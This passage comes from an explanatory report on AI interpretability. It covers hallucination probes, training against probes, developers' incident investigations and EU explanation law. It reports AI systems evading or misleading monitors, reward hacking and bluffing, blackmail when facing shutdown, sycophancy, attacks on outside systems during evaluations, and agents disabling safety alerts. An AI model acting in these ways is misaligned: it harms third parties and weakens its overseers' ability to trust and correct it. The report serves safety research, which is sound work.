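A probe trained on one model worked almost as well on text from another, with AUCs typically within 0.02 to 0.04. This is useful in practice, but it is evidence against treating a probe's success as an explanation of the hallucination. A model that only reads a false statement doesn't contain the computation that produced it. The probe may be detecting whether the statement fits the information stored in the reading model. That would explain why larger models made better detectors, and why all of them were better at checking text from smaller models.

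*Grounding Probes* (2026) deliberately uses a separate "observer" model and concludes that detecting hallucinations doesn't require the activations of the model that wrote the text. The study didn't compare its observers with probes on the writing model, so the observers may miss information that only the writing model's activations contain.

A probe can also score perfectly by using a shortcut. In one experiment in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), the correct answer depended on comparing two numbers under a rule. When the rule was always "greater", a probe could reach an AUC of 1.000. When the researchers reversed the rule without retraining the probe, its AUC fell to 0.000 at two layers, which means it ranked every case backwards. It had learned to read the sizes of the numbers instead of whether the answer was true. Shortcuts matter in practice because superficial clues are widespread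 in popular hallucination datasets, as *PARALLAX* (2026) reports.

Interventions give better evidence of a cause. Anthropic intervened on the "known answer" features, and another team tried it with individual neurons.

### Hallucination-associated neurons

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how much each neuron contributed to correct and false answers to trivia questions. They then trained a classifier with a penalty that pushes most neurons' weights to zero. In each of the six models, fewer than one neuron in a thousand kept a nonzero weight. Using only these neurons, the classifier identified false answers to new trivia questions with 70% to 84% accuracy. With the same number of randomly chosen neurons, accuracy was 56% to 68%, so some of the information is spread widely through the network.

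The classifiers mostly carried over to biomedical questions and to questions about invented things. An exception was Llama-3.1-8B, whose classifier was right only 43% of the time on invented things, worse than a classifier that used random neurons.

When Cheng Gao and colleagues amplified the neurons' activations, the models generally became more likely to accept false premises and misleading text, abandon correct answers under pressure and follow harmful instructions. Suppressing the neurons generally had the opposite effect. The researchers conclude that the neurons represent "over-compliance", a tendency to give users what they ask for even at the expense of truth. The neurons also predicted hallucinations in the base models.

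This idea is appealing because it would connect invented answers with flattery and other failures. Later tests support the detection results better than the claim to have found a distinct set of hallucination neurons. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the search on two models with 4 billion weights. Detection worked, with AUCs from 0.61 to 0.97 depending on the model and the questions. But 19 of the 22 neurons selected in one model were closely correlated with neurons the method had left out. When several neurons carry the same information, this kind of penalty picks among them more or less arbitrarily, so repeating the search on resampled data gave only partly overlapping sets.

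Switching off the selected neurons lowered that model's accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%. Cavus and colleagues reasonably take this as confirmation that the neurons have a causal effect, but one would hope that removing a cause of hallucination would raise accuracy. They counted refusals as wrong, so accuracy may have fallen because the model made fewer lucky guesses. Counting wrong answers and refusals separately could settle this.

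Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained hallucination classifiers in six domains and tested each one in the others. The average AUC was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains, which shows that a detector trained on trivia may be nearly useless for other kinds of error. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that hallucination has no universal signature in the neurons, but their data can't quite establish that. The study counted any wrong answer as a hallucination, and several of the domains, such as judging the sentiment of financial news or making moral judgements, have little to do with invented facts.

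### Using a probe as a reward

A detector can help reduce errors even if it doesn't explain them. Goodfire used probes to train Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model with 12 billion weights, to correct itself. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, describe the procedure:

1. One probe finds factual claims in the model's answer, and a second estimates whether each is false.
2. When the second probe flags a claim, the model decides in a separate context whether to maintain, retract or correct it, and writes a response.
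3. Two more probes, one for retractions and one for corrections, estimate whether the response resolves the error. The reward is this estimate multiplied by scores for being readable and on topic.
4. Reinforcement learning then trains the model on these rewards.

Goodfire trained the probes on judgements by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model, which mostly used web search. Once trained, the probes are far cheaper to run than Gemini. Goodfire spent about $3,800 on rewards for the first 300 training steps and estimates that using Gemini instead would have cost about $344,000.

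The headline result is a 58% reduction in hallucinations, but most of this depends on the probes running alongside the finished model:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The model makes fewer false claims by itself | 10 |
| Corrections inserted into an answer make the rest of it more accurate | 35 |
| Corrections and retractions resolve the flagged claims | 13 |

The 58% reduction also requires generating 32 candidate responses to each flagged claim and using the probes to choose among them. The trained model alone achieves the 10% reduction. The original model, with the same monitoring and inserted corrections, achieved a reduction of roughly 31%, so much of the improvement beyond 10% doesn't require the training.

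The 10% improvement seems real. It didn't come from making fewer claims, since the trained model made about as many factual claims per answer as before (63.4 compared with 63.6), and its scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed. However, Gemini both supplied the training labels and graded the final results, so any consistent mistake in its grading would make the method look better than it is. Prasad and colleagues did also check samples by hand.

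### Could the model learn to fool the probe?

Many safety researchers object to this kind of training. If developers penalize a model whenever a detector finds something bad, the model may learn to do the same thing in a way the detector misses. The problem would then remain, and the developers could no longer use the detector to find it. The forum post *goodfire and training on interpretability* calls Goodfire's plan an instance of "The Most Forbidden Technique", a name for training against the tools meant to reveal what a model is doing.

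In *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, Goodfire agrees that the simplest way to train a model against a probe fails. If gradient descent can adjust the model through the probe, the model learns to fool the probe. Goodfire's main safeguard is to run the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it reads the trained model's output. The trained model therefore can't raise its reward by rearranging its own activations.

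This blocks the most direct form of evasion, but the model could still learn to write responses that the frozen copy mistakes for good corrections. Goodfire's results suggest this didn't happen much, since Gemini, which could search the web, also found fewer errors. Prasad and colleagues accept that more training might change this.

Goodfire also reports that probes still work on the trained model's activations. For the probes that flag false claims, this evidence is weaker than it sounds because training never rewarded the model for changing their readings. For the reward probes, Goodfire compared responses chosen using readings from the original model with those chosen using readings from the trained model, and found almost no difference in how many errors they fixed or retracted. This test is more relevant, but it used only one random seed.

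Probes can also become less reliable without any pressure to evade them. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), reinforcement learning on programming tasks reduced a frozen probe's score from 0.864 to 0.714. The score of a probe retrained at each stage fell only to 0.792, so part of the information remained in a form that the frozen probe couldn't read.

In ten runs reported in *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), reinforcement learning taught a model to bluff on problems whose answers it couldn't derive. A probe fitted before this training could still distinguish those problems from solvable ones, with AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.99. But its average score for the unsolvable problems had risen above zero, the cutoff for classifying a problem as solvable, so a developer who kept that cutoff would have missed many of the bluffs.

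How much this matters depends partly on how developers use the probes. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, a forum post defending such research, argues that repeatedly retraining a probe is more worrying than keeping it frozen, because retraining could push the model towards representations that no probe can read. A comment on the post raises a different concern, that researchers need interpretability tools as an independent test of whether a model is safe. Goodfire suggests training with one set of tools and testing with another. This is sensible, but it only works if the two sets don't share blind spots, which the hallucination experiments didn't test.

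### Which hallucinations the mechanism explains

The known-entity mechanism best explains cases where a model recognizes a name but lacks the fact, and answers when it should have declined. It also explains why the model answers a question about Obama with an error like "Chicago" instead of declining, because his name is familiar. It doesn't explain why the model retrieves the wrong city, which would require tracing the recall itself.

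Other errors don't seem to involve recognizing a name. The mechanism doesn't explain why DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", why models fill in details missing from a web page, or why they occasionally fail easy questions they usually get right. Some of these errors may come from a shared tendency of models to comply, as the work on H-neurons suggests, but nobody has traced them step by step.

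The evidence is also old for this field, since Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 all date from 2024. No comparable tracing seems to have been published for a model released in 2026. Current models may have the same mechanism, because the open-model results suggest that it begins in pretraining. But many of them now reason at length before answering, which gives them more chances to detect that a fact is missing, or to produce reasoning that supports a guess.

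Researchers could test the explanation directly on DeepSeek-V3 because its weights are public. They would first have to find features that distinguish names of people the model has learned facts about from other names, then check whether the features for the first group are active for Kalai. If suppressing those features made the model decline to give a birthday, while suppressing random features didn't, the mechanism would probably be part of the reason it answered "3 July".

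## Case reports: how developers look for the cause of a failure

When a model that people already use starts to fail, developers rarely begin by looking for features. They first have to find out whether the model itself is at fault, because the software that runs it can also spoil its answers. Their published investigations suggest roughly this order of work:

1. Reproduce the fault.
2. Rule out errors in the software and hardware that run the model.
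3. Compare the model with other versions.
4. Search the training rewards and data for anything that could have taught the behaviour.
5. Retrain the model without the suspected ingredient.
6. Look at the model's activations.

Few investigations include every step. Developers often stop when a fix works, and some look at activations before they search the training data.

### Three bugs that looked like a worse model

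In August 2025 users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. As Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains, the company found three bugs, all in the software that runs the model:

- A routing error sent some requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer prompts. It affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, and 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic over its servers.
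- A faulty setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense, so someone who wrote in English might find a Thai word in the answer.
- A bug in a compiler, which translates programs into instructions for Google's AI chips, sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration.

The compiler bug was the hardest to pin down. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and running debugging tools could make the fault appear or disappear. A workaround for an earlier problem had also hidden the bug until Anthropic removed it in August. The best evidence came from a short program that reproduced the error on the AI chips but gave correct results on an ordinary processor. Studying the model's neurons would not have revealed the cause, because the error arose after the model had computed its scores.

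Anthropic's own tests had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations the company's engineers could read.

The evidence that the compiler bug affected Sonnet 4 was weaker. Anthropic couldn't reproduce the bug on that model but reversed the change anyway. If complaints then stopped, that wouldn't show that the bug had affected Sonnet 4, because Anthropic fixed the other two bugs in the same few weeks.

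### A rise in hallucinations without a known cause

In April 2025 OpenAI released two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. Both hallucinated more often than its older model o1 on PersonQA, the company's test of facts about people. The table gives percentages from OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card*. The last column is valid only if the other two are shares of all questions.

| Model | Correct | Hallucinated | Neither |
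|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47 | 16 | 37 |
| o3 | 59 | 33 | 8 |
| o4-mini | 36 | 48 | 16 |

OpenAI expected o4-mini to do badly because smaller models have less knowledge. It observed that o3 makes more claims overall, both true and false. This fits the figures, since out of every 100 questions, o3 answered 29 more than o1 and got 12 more right and 17 more wrong. If o1 mostly declined questions it couldn't answer, many of the extra answers would probably be wrong.

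This describes what changed but doesn't explain why training made o3 more willing to answer. OpenAI wrote that "more research is needed to understand the cause of these results." Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, suggested that reinforcement learning might strengthen a tendency to make things up, which other training usually suppresses. Kalai and colleagues' statistical explanation, that tests reward guessing, is also consistent with the figures. To test either idea, OpenAI could retrain o3 with a reward for declining to answer, but it doesn't seem to have published such an experiment. Outsiders couldn't repeat the original measurement, since Willison (2025), in *21st April 2025*, found no published details of PersonQA.

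In August 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5, when reasoning, had a hallucination rate 65% lower than o3's on prompts typical of ChatGPT use. GPT-5-mini also declined to answer far more SimpleQA questions than o4-mini had. Training a model to reason therefore doesn't have to make it hallucinate more, but OpenAI changed too much between these models to tell from this comparison what had gone wrong in o3.

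### Flattery from a combination of changes

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. The forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first explanation, which was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

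A few days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account. The model update combined changes to how OpenAI used feedback, memory and newer data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

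A small shift in the balance of rewards can have this effect. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal makes up 80% of the reward and users' ratings the rest, the honest reply gets the higher reward, 0.74 to 0.66. If the main signal makes up only 60%, the flattering reply gets the higher reward, 0.72 to 0.68, and training reinforces flattery.

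The explanation is plausible, but OpenAI called it an early assessment and reported no retraining to test it. The company withdrew all the changes at once, so a return to normal behaviour would show that the update was to blame, but not which part of it. With three changes, a full test would require eight models, one for each combination of changes. OpenAI also had no test for sycophancy in its release process, so it lacked a simple way to compare versions before users complained. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the good test results.

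### Goblins in the reward

OpenAI had much stronger evidence when it investigated an odd verbal habit. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company found the first real clue a few months later, in GPT-5.4. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT, which accounted for only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". Nerdy responses therefore used the word about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses.

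The instructions for the Nerdy personality asked for playful language but didn't mention goblins. OpenAI next compared responses to the same task during reinforcement learning, some containing "goblin" or "gremlin" and some not. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward for being Nerdy was higher for responses containing these words.

OpenAI still had to explain why goblins also appeared without the Nerdy personality. It tracked the habit through training and found that it grew by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from one setting to the other. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data then found many examples with creature words. Models had written some of the fine-tuning data, so one model's habit could pass to the next.

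The case is convincing because the habit, the reward and the data all support the same explanation. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but it reported no comparison with a model trained without that reward and the data it filtered out. GPT-5.5 can't serve as that comparison, because its training began before OpenAI found the cause. It mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4, although it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI had to add an instruction against mentioning goblins to Codex, its programming tool.

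### Tracing an answer to the training data

OpenAI knew which words to search for, but most errors have no such marker. Influence functions offer a more general way to find the training examples behind an answer. They estimate how the answer would change if an example $z$ had counted slightly more in training:

$$I(z) = -\nabla f^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z)$$

Here $f$ is the log-probability of the answer, and $L(z)$ is the model's loss on the example $z$. Each gradient, $\nabla$, lists how much a quantity changes as each weight increases. $H$ measures how sharply the total training loss curves in each direction, so a change that would make the model worse on other text counts for less. A positive $I(z)$ means the example made the answer more likely.

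For a model with 52 billion weights, $H$ would have about $2.7 \times 10^{21}$ entries. In 2023 Roger Grosse and coauthors at Anthropic used an approximation to apply the method to models up to that size. In smaller models, the most influential passages tended to share words with the answer, while in larger ones they tended to share its ideas. The influence was usually spread over many passages, so an investigator often won't find a single document behind an error.

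OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, searches the trillions of tokens used to train the institute's open OLMo models for passages that match parts of an answer word for word. In one example, OLMo correctly calculated that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10, and the tool found the same line of working in the training data. This suggests the model might have memorized the line, but a match doesn't prove that the passage caused the answer, since the model might have given the same answer if the passage had been removed from its training data.

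With a search like this, DeepSeek could at least establish whether Kalai's birthday was in the text that DeepSeek-V3 learned from.

### Comparing models from the inside

Developers can give two versions of a model the same prompts and compare their answers or activations. The comparison is most informative when the versions differ in only one respect. In June 2025, OpenAI had such a pair in GPT-4o and a version its researchers had fine-tuned on narrow sets of bad answers, such as incorrect health advice. The fine-tuned version also misbehaved on unrelated questions.

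Researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find features that had become more active after fine-tuning. One of the most important, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Boosting this feature in the original model caused misbehaviour, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned model made misbehaviour less common. Further training on a few hundred good examples largely restored normal behaviour.

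Examining the model's internals helped here because the bad answers alone don't explain why the problem spread. The model seems to have learned to act like a certain kind of character, which affects far more than health advice. But the researchers had caused the failure themselves, so they already knew which data was responsible, whereas a developer investigating an ordinary failure has to find that out too.

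### What Claude said and what it did

The most detailed investigation of 2026 reversed part of its first diagnosis. Anthropic had been testing Claude's hacking skills with exercises that required it to break into a fictional company's computer and find hidden information. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a setup error had left a connection open. In one exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious program on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed, and 15 outside systems ran it. The model repeatedly wrote in its chain of thought that it was in a simulation.

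In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) took what Claude said it believed at face value and concluded that the incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The forum post *Claude also hacked external companies during cyber evals* suggested instead that Claude had been rationalizing. In September, Anthropic came to a similar view and admitted that it had relied too much on Claude's stated beliefs.

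The main evidence came from replaying the incident. Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence separately, and the copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model had explicitly attributed only 1% to real systems. It could evidently recognize the signs but interpreted them differently during its task.

The researchers then edited the record just before the model committed to the attack. When they added stronger signs that the system was real, the model said the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without those signs. It stopped using the original route only when a line explicitly stated that the system was on the public internet. These results are strong evidence against the idea that Claude attacked only because it sincerely thought nothing was real.

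Examining the model's activations added less. Natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into English, produced text indicating "this is real" at 44 of the 234 steps where the model wrote that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic calls this weak evidence because the tool can produce false descriptions. The figure would be easier to interpret alongside the rate for a model that really was in a simulation. Anthropic's researchers still put the most trust in the chain of thought and Claude's answers to follow-up questions, because they have the most experience interpreting these.

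Yet the chain of thought also misled one of Anthropic's automated monitors. Mythos 5 claimed in its reasoning to be in a simulation, and the monitor also treated this as true. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the reasoning, and about 50% when it saw only the actions and their results.

In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. The models differ in many ways, so the comparison does not show why the rate fell.

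### Retraining to test a suspected cause

Anthropic also looked for the source of this biased reasoning in Mythos 5's training. Milder forms appeared in 3.4% of training episodes early in reinforcement learning and in 2.0% late in it, so the training didn't seem to encourage such reasoning overall.

Another possible cause was the lack of deliberately impossible tasks in Mythos 5's training. In these tasks, a model earns a reward only by accepting failure. Anthropic had left them out partly because it feared that they made models lazy. To test their effect, researchers took a saved copy from midway through reinforcement learning and trained it with a wider range of such tasks. They scored biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where lower is better. The saved copy averaged about 5.2, the finished Mythos 5 about 4.1 and the new version about 2.8.

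This is the closest any of these investigations came to a controlled experiment. Anthropic now considers leaving out the tasks a mistake, but the saved copy already scored worse than the finished model. The missing tasks can explain why training didn't remove more of the biased reasoning, but not where that reasoning came from. Anthropic says it found no definitive root cause.

Researchers can also add a suspected cause instead of removing it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on 80 flawed tasks that it could pass by cheating. They then tested it in a simplified simulation of an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The model carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while the eight ordinary Claude models never did.

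The simulation was based on a real incident. OpenAI reported that its agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 while trying to solve test tasks. The company found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings when the proper tools failed. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* gives the example of an agent that had to recreate a program but found a way to read the original, copied it and earned the reward.

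Anthropic's experiment makes OpenAI's explanation more credible, since it shows that rewarding cheating can lead to such attacks. It can't show how much such rewards contributed to OpenAI's incident, because it used a different company's model and a high concentration of flawed tasks. Outside investigators from Redwood Research and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. According to their summary, which beSpacific (2026) reposted, the earlier training incidents and OpenAI's own investigation were outside their scope. They therefore didn't check the part of OpenAI's explanation about training.

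### The cases developers publish

Developers decide which investigations to publish, so these cases can't show how often they find a cause. A solved case makes a better article than an unsolved one, and a company may not want to describe its training in detail. Developers do disclose some unsolved cases. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had weakened a safety-monitoring system during two coding tasks and that it had no satisfying explanation (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Admits Its AI Agents Disabled Internal Safety Alerts*, 2026).

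In its review, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and found four incidents of this severity. No developer has published a similar count of the failures it investigated and the causes it confirmed.

Fixing a failure does not always reveal its cause. In tests where Claude faced being shut down, some versions resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs. Anthropic first suspected that the later stages of training had encouraged this. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company now believes that the tendency was already present after pretraining and that the later stages failed to suppress it. Better training in those stages should reduce the blackmail under either explanation.

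## What developers and laws ask for

In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the company wanted interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. The company's trouble the following year in finding a root cause for its cybersecurity incidents casts some doubt on that target. Developers can examine every part of their own models, so their goals are useful evidence of how much they think anyone can explain, though these goals also depend on what a company needs soon and what it hopes to sell.

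### Two large labs narrow their aims

Amodei considered interpretability urgent mainly because a deceptive model would behave well when people watched it, so testing behaviour could never rule deception out. He expected AI systems with the abilities of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" as soon as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic had found about 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts. He thought a dependable "MRI for AI" was 5 to 10 years away.

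The 2027 target now looks very hard to reach. Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks did not reveal misalignment as severe as that in the cybersecurity incidents. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment stress-testing, wrote in September 2026 that auditing models was "starting to get really hard" and would need new techniques (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Behind the Curtain*).

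Google DeepMind's interpretability team was the first to give up on reverse-engineering whole networks, announcing on 1 December 2025 that it had turned to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. In this approach, researchers pick a safety problem, find a measurable task that stands in for it, and try the simplest methods first. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) say they were disappointed by the progress of ambitious reverse-engineering, including their own work. The approximation error of sparse autoencoders showed no sign of disappearing, and models can compensate when researchers switch a part off, which makes the results of interventions harder to interpret. Current models also use tools and write long chains of reasoning, which makes their behaviour far more complicated to explain.

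The DeepMind team's favourite example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of the company's existing alignment tests, apparently because it could tell that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers took the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts and subtracted that direction while the model ran. The rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. The researchers did not need to understand the rest of the network, and features from sparse autoencoders worked no better than this subtraction. The DeepMind team warns, however, that it is hard to tell whether such an intervention has removed the model's awareness of the test or disturbed the model in some other way.

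Anthropic's team followed a year later. In the December 2026 update, Lindsey says the team prefers work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that investigations of real incidents often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, which its text may not reveal. The team also continues some basic research on how models think and generalize.

DeepMind's researchers say that the ambitious methods fell short, which is direct evidence about what is achievable. Lindsey's reasons for changing course, by contrast, are mostly about urgency, and a team could set aside a long project for such reasons while still believing it would work. Neither team claims to have shown that complete understanding is impossible.

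### Steering what a model learns

Goodfire wants to use interpretability during training, a programme it calls intentional design. It wants to see what a model would learn from each training example and then choose which of those lessons to keep. The company doesn't propose writing networks by hand or giving them a readable structure.

Goodfire illustrates this with a text that does simple mathematics in the voice of a pirate. Training on many such texts makes a model better at mathematics but also makes it talk like a pirate. To separate the lessons, the researchers give each sparse autoencoder feature $i$ a score:

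$$s_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_{i,t}\,(d_i \cdot g_t)$$

Here $d_i$ is the feature's direction, $f_{i,t}$ its activation at token $t$, $g_t$ the gradient in the residual stream at that token, and $T$ the number of tokens. A score far from zero means that the example would strongly affect that feature. The list of features for this text included mathematics, pirate talk, encouraging language, and sentences that begin with "So".

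A developer could then ask for the mathematics without the rest. Simply deleting the pirate directions from the gradient fails because the model learns another way to express the same thing. Goodfire says that other algorithms avoid this problem, though so far they work only on fairly simple behaviours. The labels might also become outdated as training changes what each part of the model does.

The programme is attractive because it gives interpretability a practical test: whether the tools make training turn out as intended. Its weakness is that a developer can refuse only the lessons on the list, and sparse autoencoders miss much of what a model represents.

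### Build it readable, or keep trying to read it

Guide Labs thinks explaining finished models is the wrong project. *Interpretable Intelligence* (Adebayo, 2024; revised March 2026) compares it to reading tea leaves. Adebayo argues that post-hoc tools assume a model organizes its knowledge in a particular way, though nothing in training makes it do so. He cites an experiment in which sparse autoencoders with random components scored about as well as fully trained ones on several standard measures.

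Adebayo also cites a transformer trained on taxi journeys in Manhattan. It gave nearly perfect directions, but the street map it had learned contained streets at impossible angles and flyovers that don't exist. The example is a good warning against inferring understanding from performance. It is a weaker argument for Guide Labs' design, because researchers discovered the bad map by studying the model after training, and a layer of named concepts wouldn't force a model to learn a better map.

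Other researchers still hope for a nearly complete account of dense networks. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* compares the task favourably with biology, because researchers can measure every part of a model and repeat any experiment. The company's founder guessed in 2025 that fewer than 150 people worked on interpretability full time, so progress might be slow because so few people work on it. Cammarata wants AI agents to run very large numbers of experiments on neurons and circuits. But the first substantial network he feels he mostly understands is his retrained InceptionV1, not a language model.

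Some readers objected to DeepMind's change of course on similar grounds. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that Newton and Darwin couldn't have said in advance how their theories would be useful, and that demanding results within ten years discourages such work. That is true of some great discoveries, but the same argument can be used to defend any research that produces nothing. DeepMind's team accepts curiosity-driven projects if they start with a time limit (the team aims for two weeks) and end with a test on a concrete task, though two weeks seems short for work like Darwin's.

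### Has any leading developer paid for readability?

No leading developer seems to have given up capability in a released model to make it easier to interpret. OpenAI built its weight-sparse transformers for research. Steerling-8B is publicly available, but a small company made it, and it scores well below the best open models of its size. DeepMind's team sees no sign that inherently interpretable designs will become cheap enough for frontier models.

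OpenAI's policy of not grading the chain of thought comes closest to a sacrifice for interpretability. But the policy protects only the text, and the company released GPT-6 Astra even though its reasoning was harder to monitor.

These choices are strong evidence of how much developers value interpretability at current prices. Developers could choose differently if customers paid for it. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would try to use interpretability to gain a commercial advantage in industries where explanations are especially valuable. He gave mortgages as an example where the law requires explanations.

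### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act sets its most detailed rules for "high-risk" systems. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus* lists credit scoring and hiring tools as examples of stand-alone high-risk systems, and medical devices and lifts as examples of products with such systems built in. The table compares the Act's two main duties to explain with those in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

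| Rule | Who owes the explanation | What it must cover | Date of application |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | The provider, to the organization using the system | How to interpret the output and use it appropriately | 2 December 2027 (stand-alone) or 2 August 2028 (in products) |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The organization using a stand-alone system, to the person affected | The system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements | 2 August 2026, with a complication |
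| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | The organization responsible for the personal data | Meaningful information about the logic involved | 25 May 2018 |

Article 13 would have applied to stand-alone systems from August 2026. The EU postponed it through an amending law that took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that one aim was to give companies the technical standards before they had to comply.

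The delay covers only the first three sections of Chapter III, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and the right to an explanation is in Article 86, in Chapter IX. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* points out that the Act's general starting date is still 2 August 2026, so the right appears to apply already. But it concerns decisions based on high-risk systems, and the article that defines those systems is in the postponed part. Someone refused a loan in December 2026 may therefore find it safer to rely on the GDPR.

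Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions made by software alone that have legal or similarly serious effects. If such a decision is allowed because of a contract or the person's consent, the person can demand a human review. Having an employee approve the result doesn't necessarily exempt an organization from these rules. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

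In February 2025, the same court explained what "the logic involved" means. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused someone a contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the person was entitled to know the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Telling the person how much the result would have changed with different data might be an adequate explanation, but a complex formula wouldn't be, because few people could understand it.

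None of these rules requires an account of the internal computation, such as which neurons or circuits produced a score. The phrase "actually applied" comes close to requiring a faithful explanation, since a plausible explanation citing principles that were not used would not satisfy it. But the phrase concerns how a person's data affected the result, which a lender can study without examining the model's internals.

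American law requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. Under the official commentary on the rule, the reasons must accurately describe the factors considered, but lenders needn't explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Amodei calls the opacity of models "literally a legal blocker" in mortgage lending, which is too strong if a lender can establish by testing which factors its model used.

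### How a dense model could comply

A provider of a dense model can meet much of Article 13 with documentation. The Act requires instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, foreseeable risks and human oversight measures. Where appropriate, the instructions must also describe how well the system works for particular groups and any features that help explain its output. For example, a provider could report how many applicants with a score of 600 later failed to repay, and warn that the score is unreliable for people with less than a year of records.

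Explaining an individual decision is harder. Many companies would use SHAP or a similar method, but Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem means its scores may not show how a slightly higher income would affect the decision. A language model's own explanation of its decision is no more reliable.

The safer method is to rerun the application with different values. If the model rejects it at an income of €30,000 and accepts it at €33,000 with everything else unchanged, the lender has directly observed that this increase changes the result. The lender should also test incomes between and beyond these two, because a dense network could accept the application at €33,000 and reject it at €35,000. It should keep a copy of the exact model version used for the decision, since an updated version might produce a different result.

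### Choosing a model for credit scoring

A simple model is the defensible first choice for an ordinary loan decision, because the data are tabular and Rudin's argument applies in full. A hypothetical scorecard might start at 500 points, subtract 60 for each recent missed payment, add 10 for each year in the current job, and subtract 2 for each percentage point of available credit in use. The lender would accept applicants with at least 430 points.

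Someone with one missed payment and four years in a job, who uses 40% of their available credit, gets

$$500 - 60 + 40 - 80 = 400$$

and the lender refuses. The explanation follows directly from the sum. Without the missed payment the score would be 460, and if the applicant used only 25% of their credit it would be 430, so either change would be enough. No separate method is needed, and the applicant can check the arithmetic.

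The lender should still compare the scorecard with a more complex model on its own past loans. If the complex model predicts defaults only slightly better, the extra work of explaining it is hard to justify. If it does much better, the lender has an argument for using it, because bad predictions also harm applicants, who may be refused loans they could repay. The lender would then need to test each refusal as described above. A scorecard can also be unfair, but its unfairness is easier to find.

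Dense language models can be useful even in decisions that must be explained, when the evidence is text. A lender could use one to copy an applicant's income from a payslip, then use a scorecard to decide whether to lend. An employee can check the number against the payslip, so nobody has to explain how the model read it. For drafting letters or summarizing policies, a dense model with good documentation and human review is usually enough, since people can judge the text itself.

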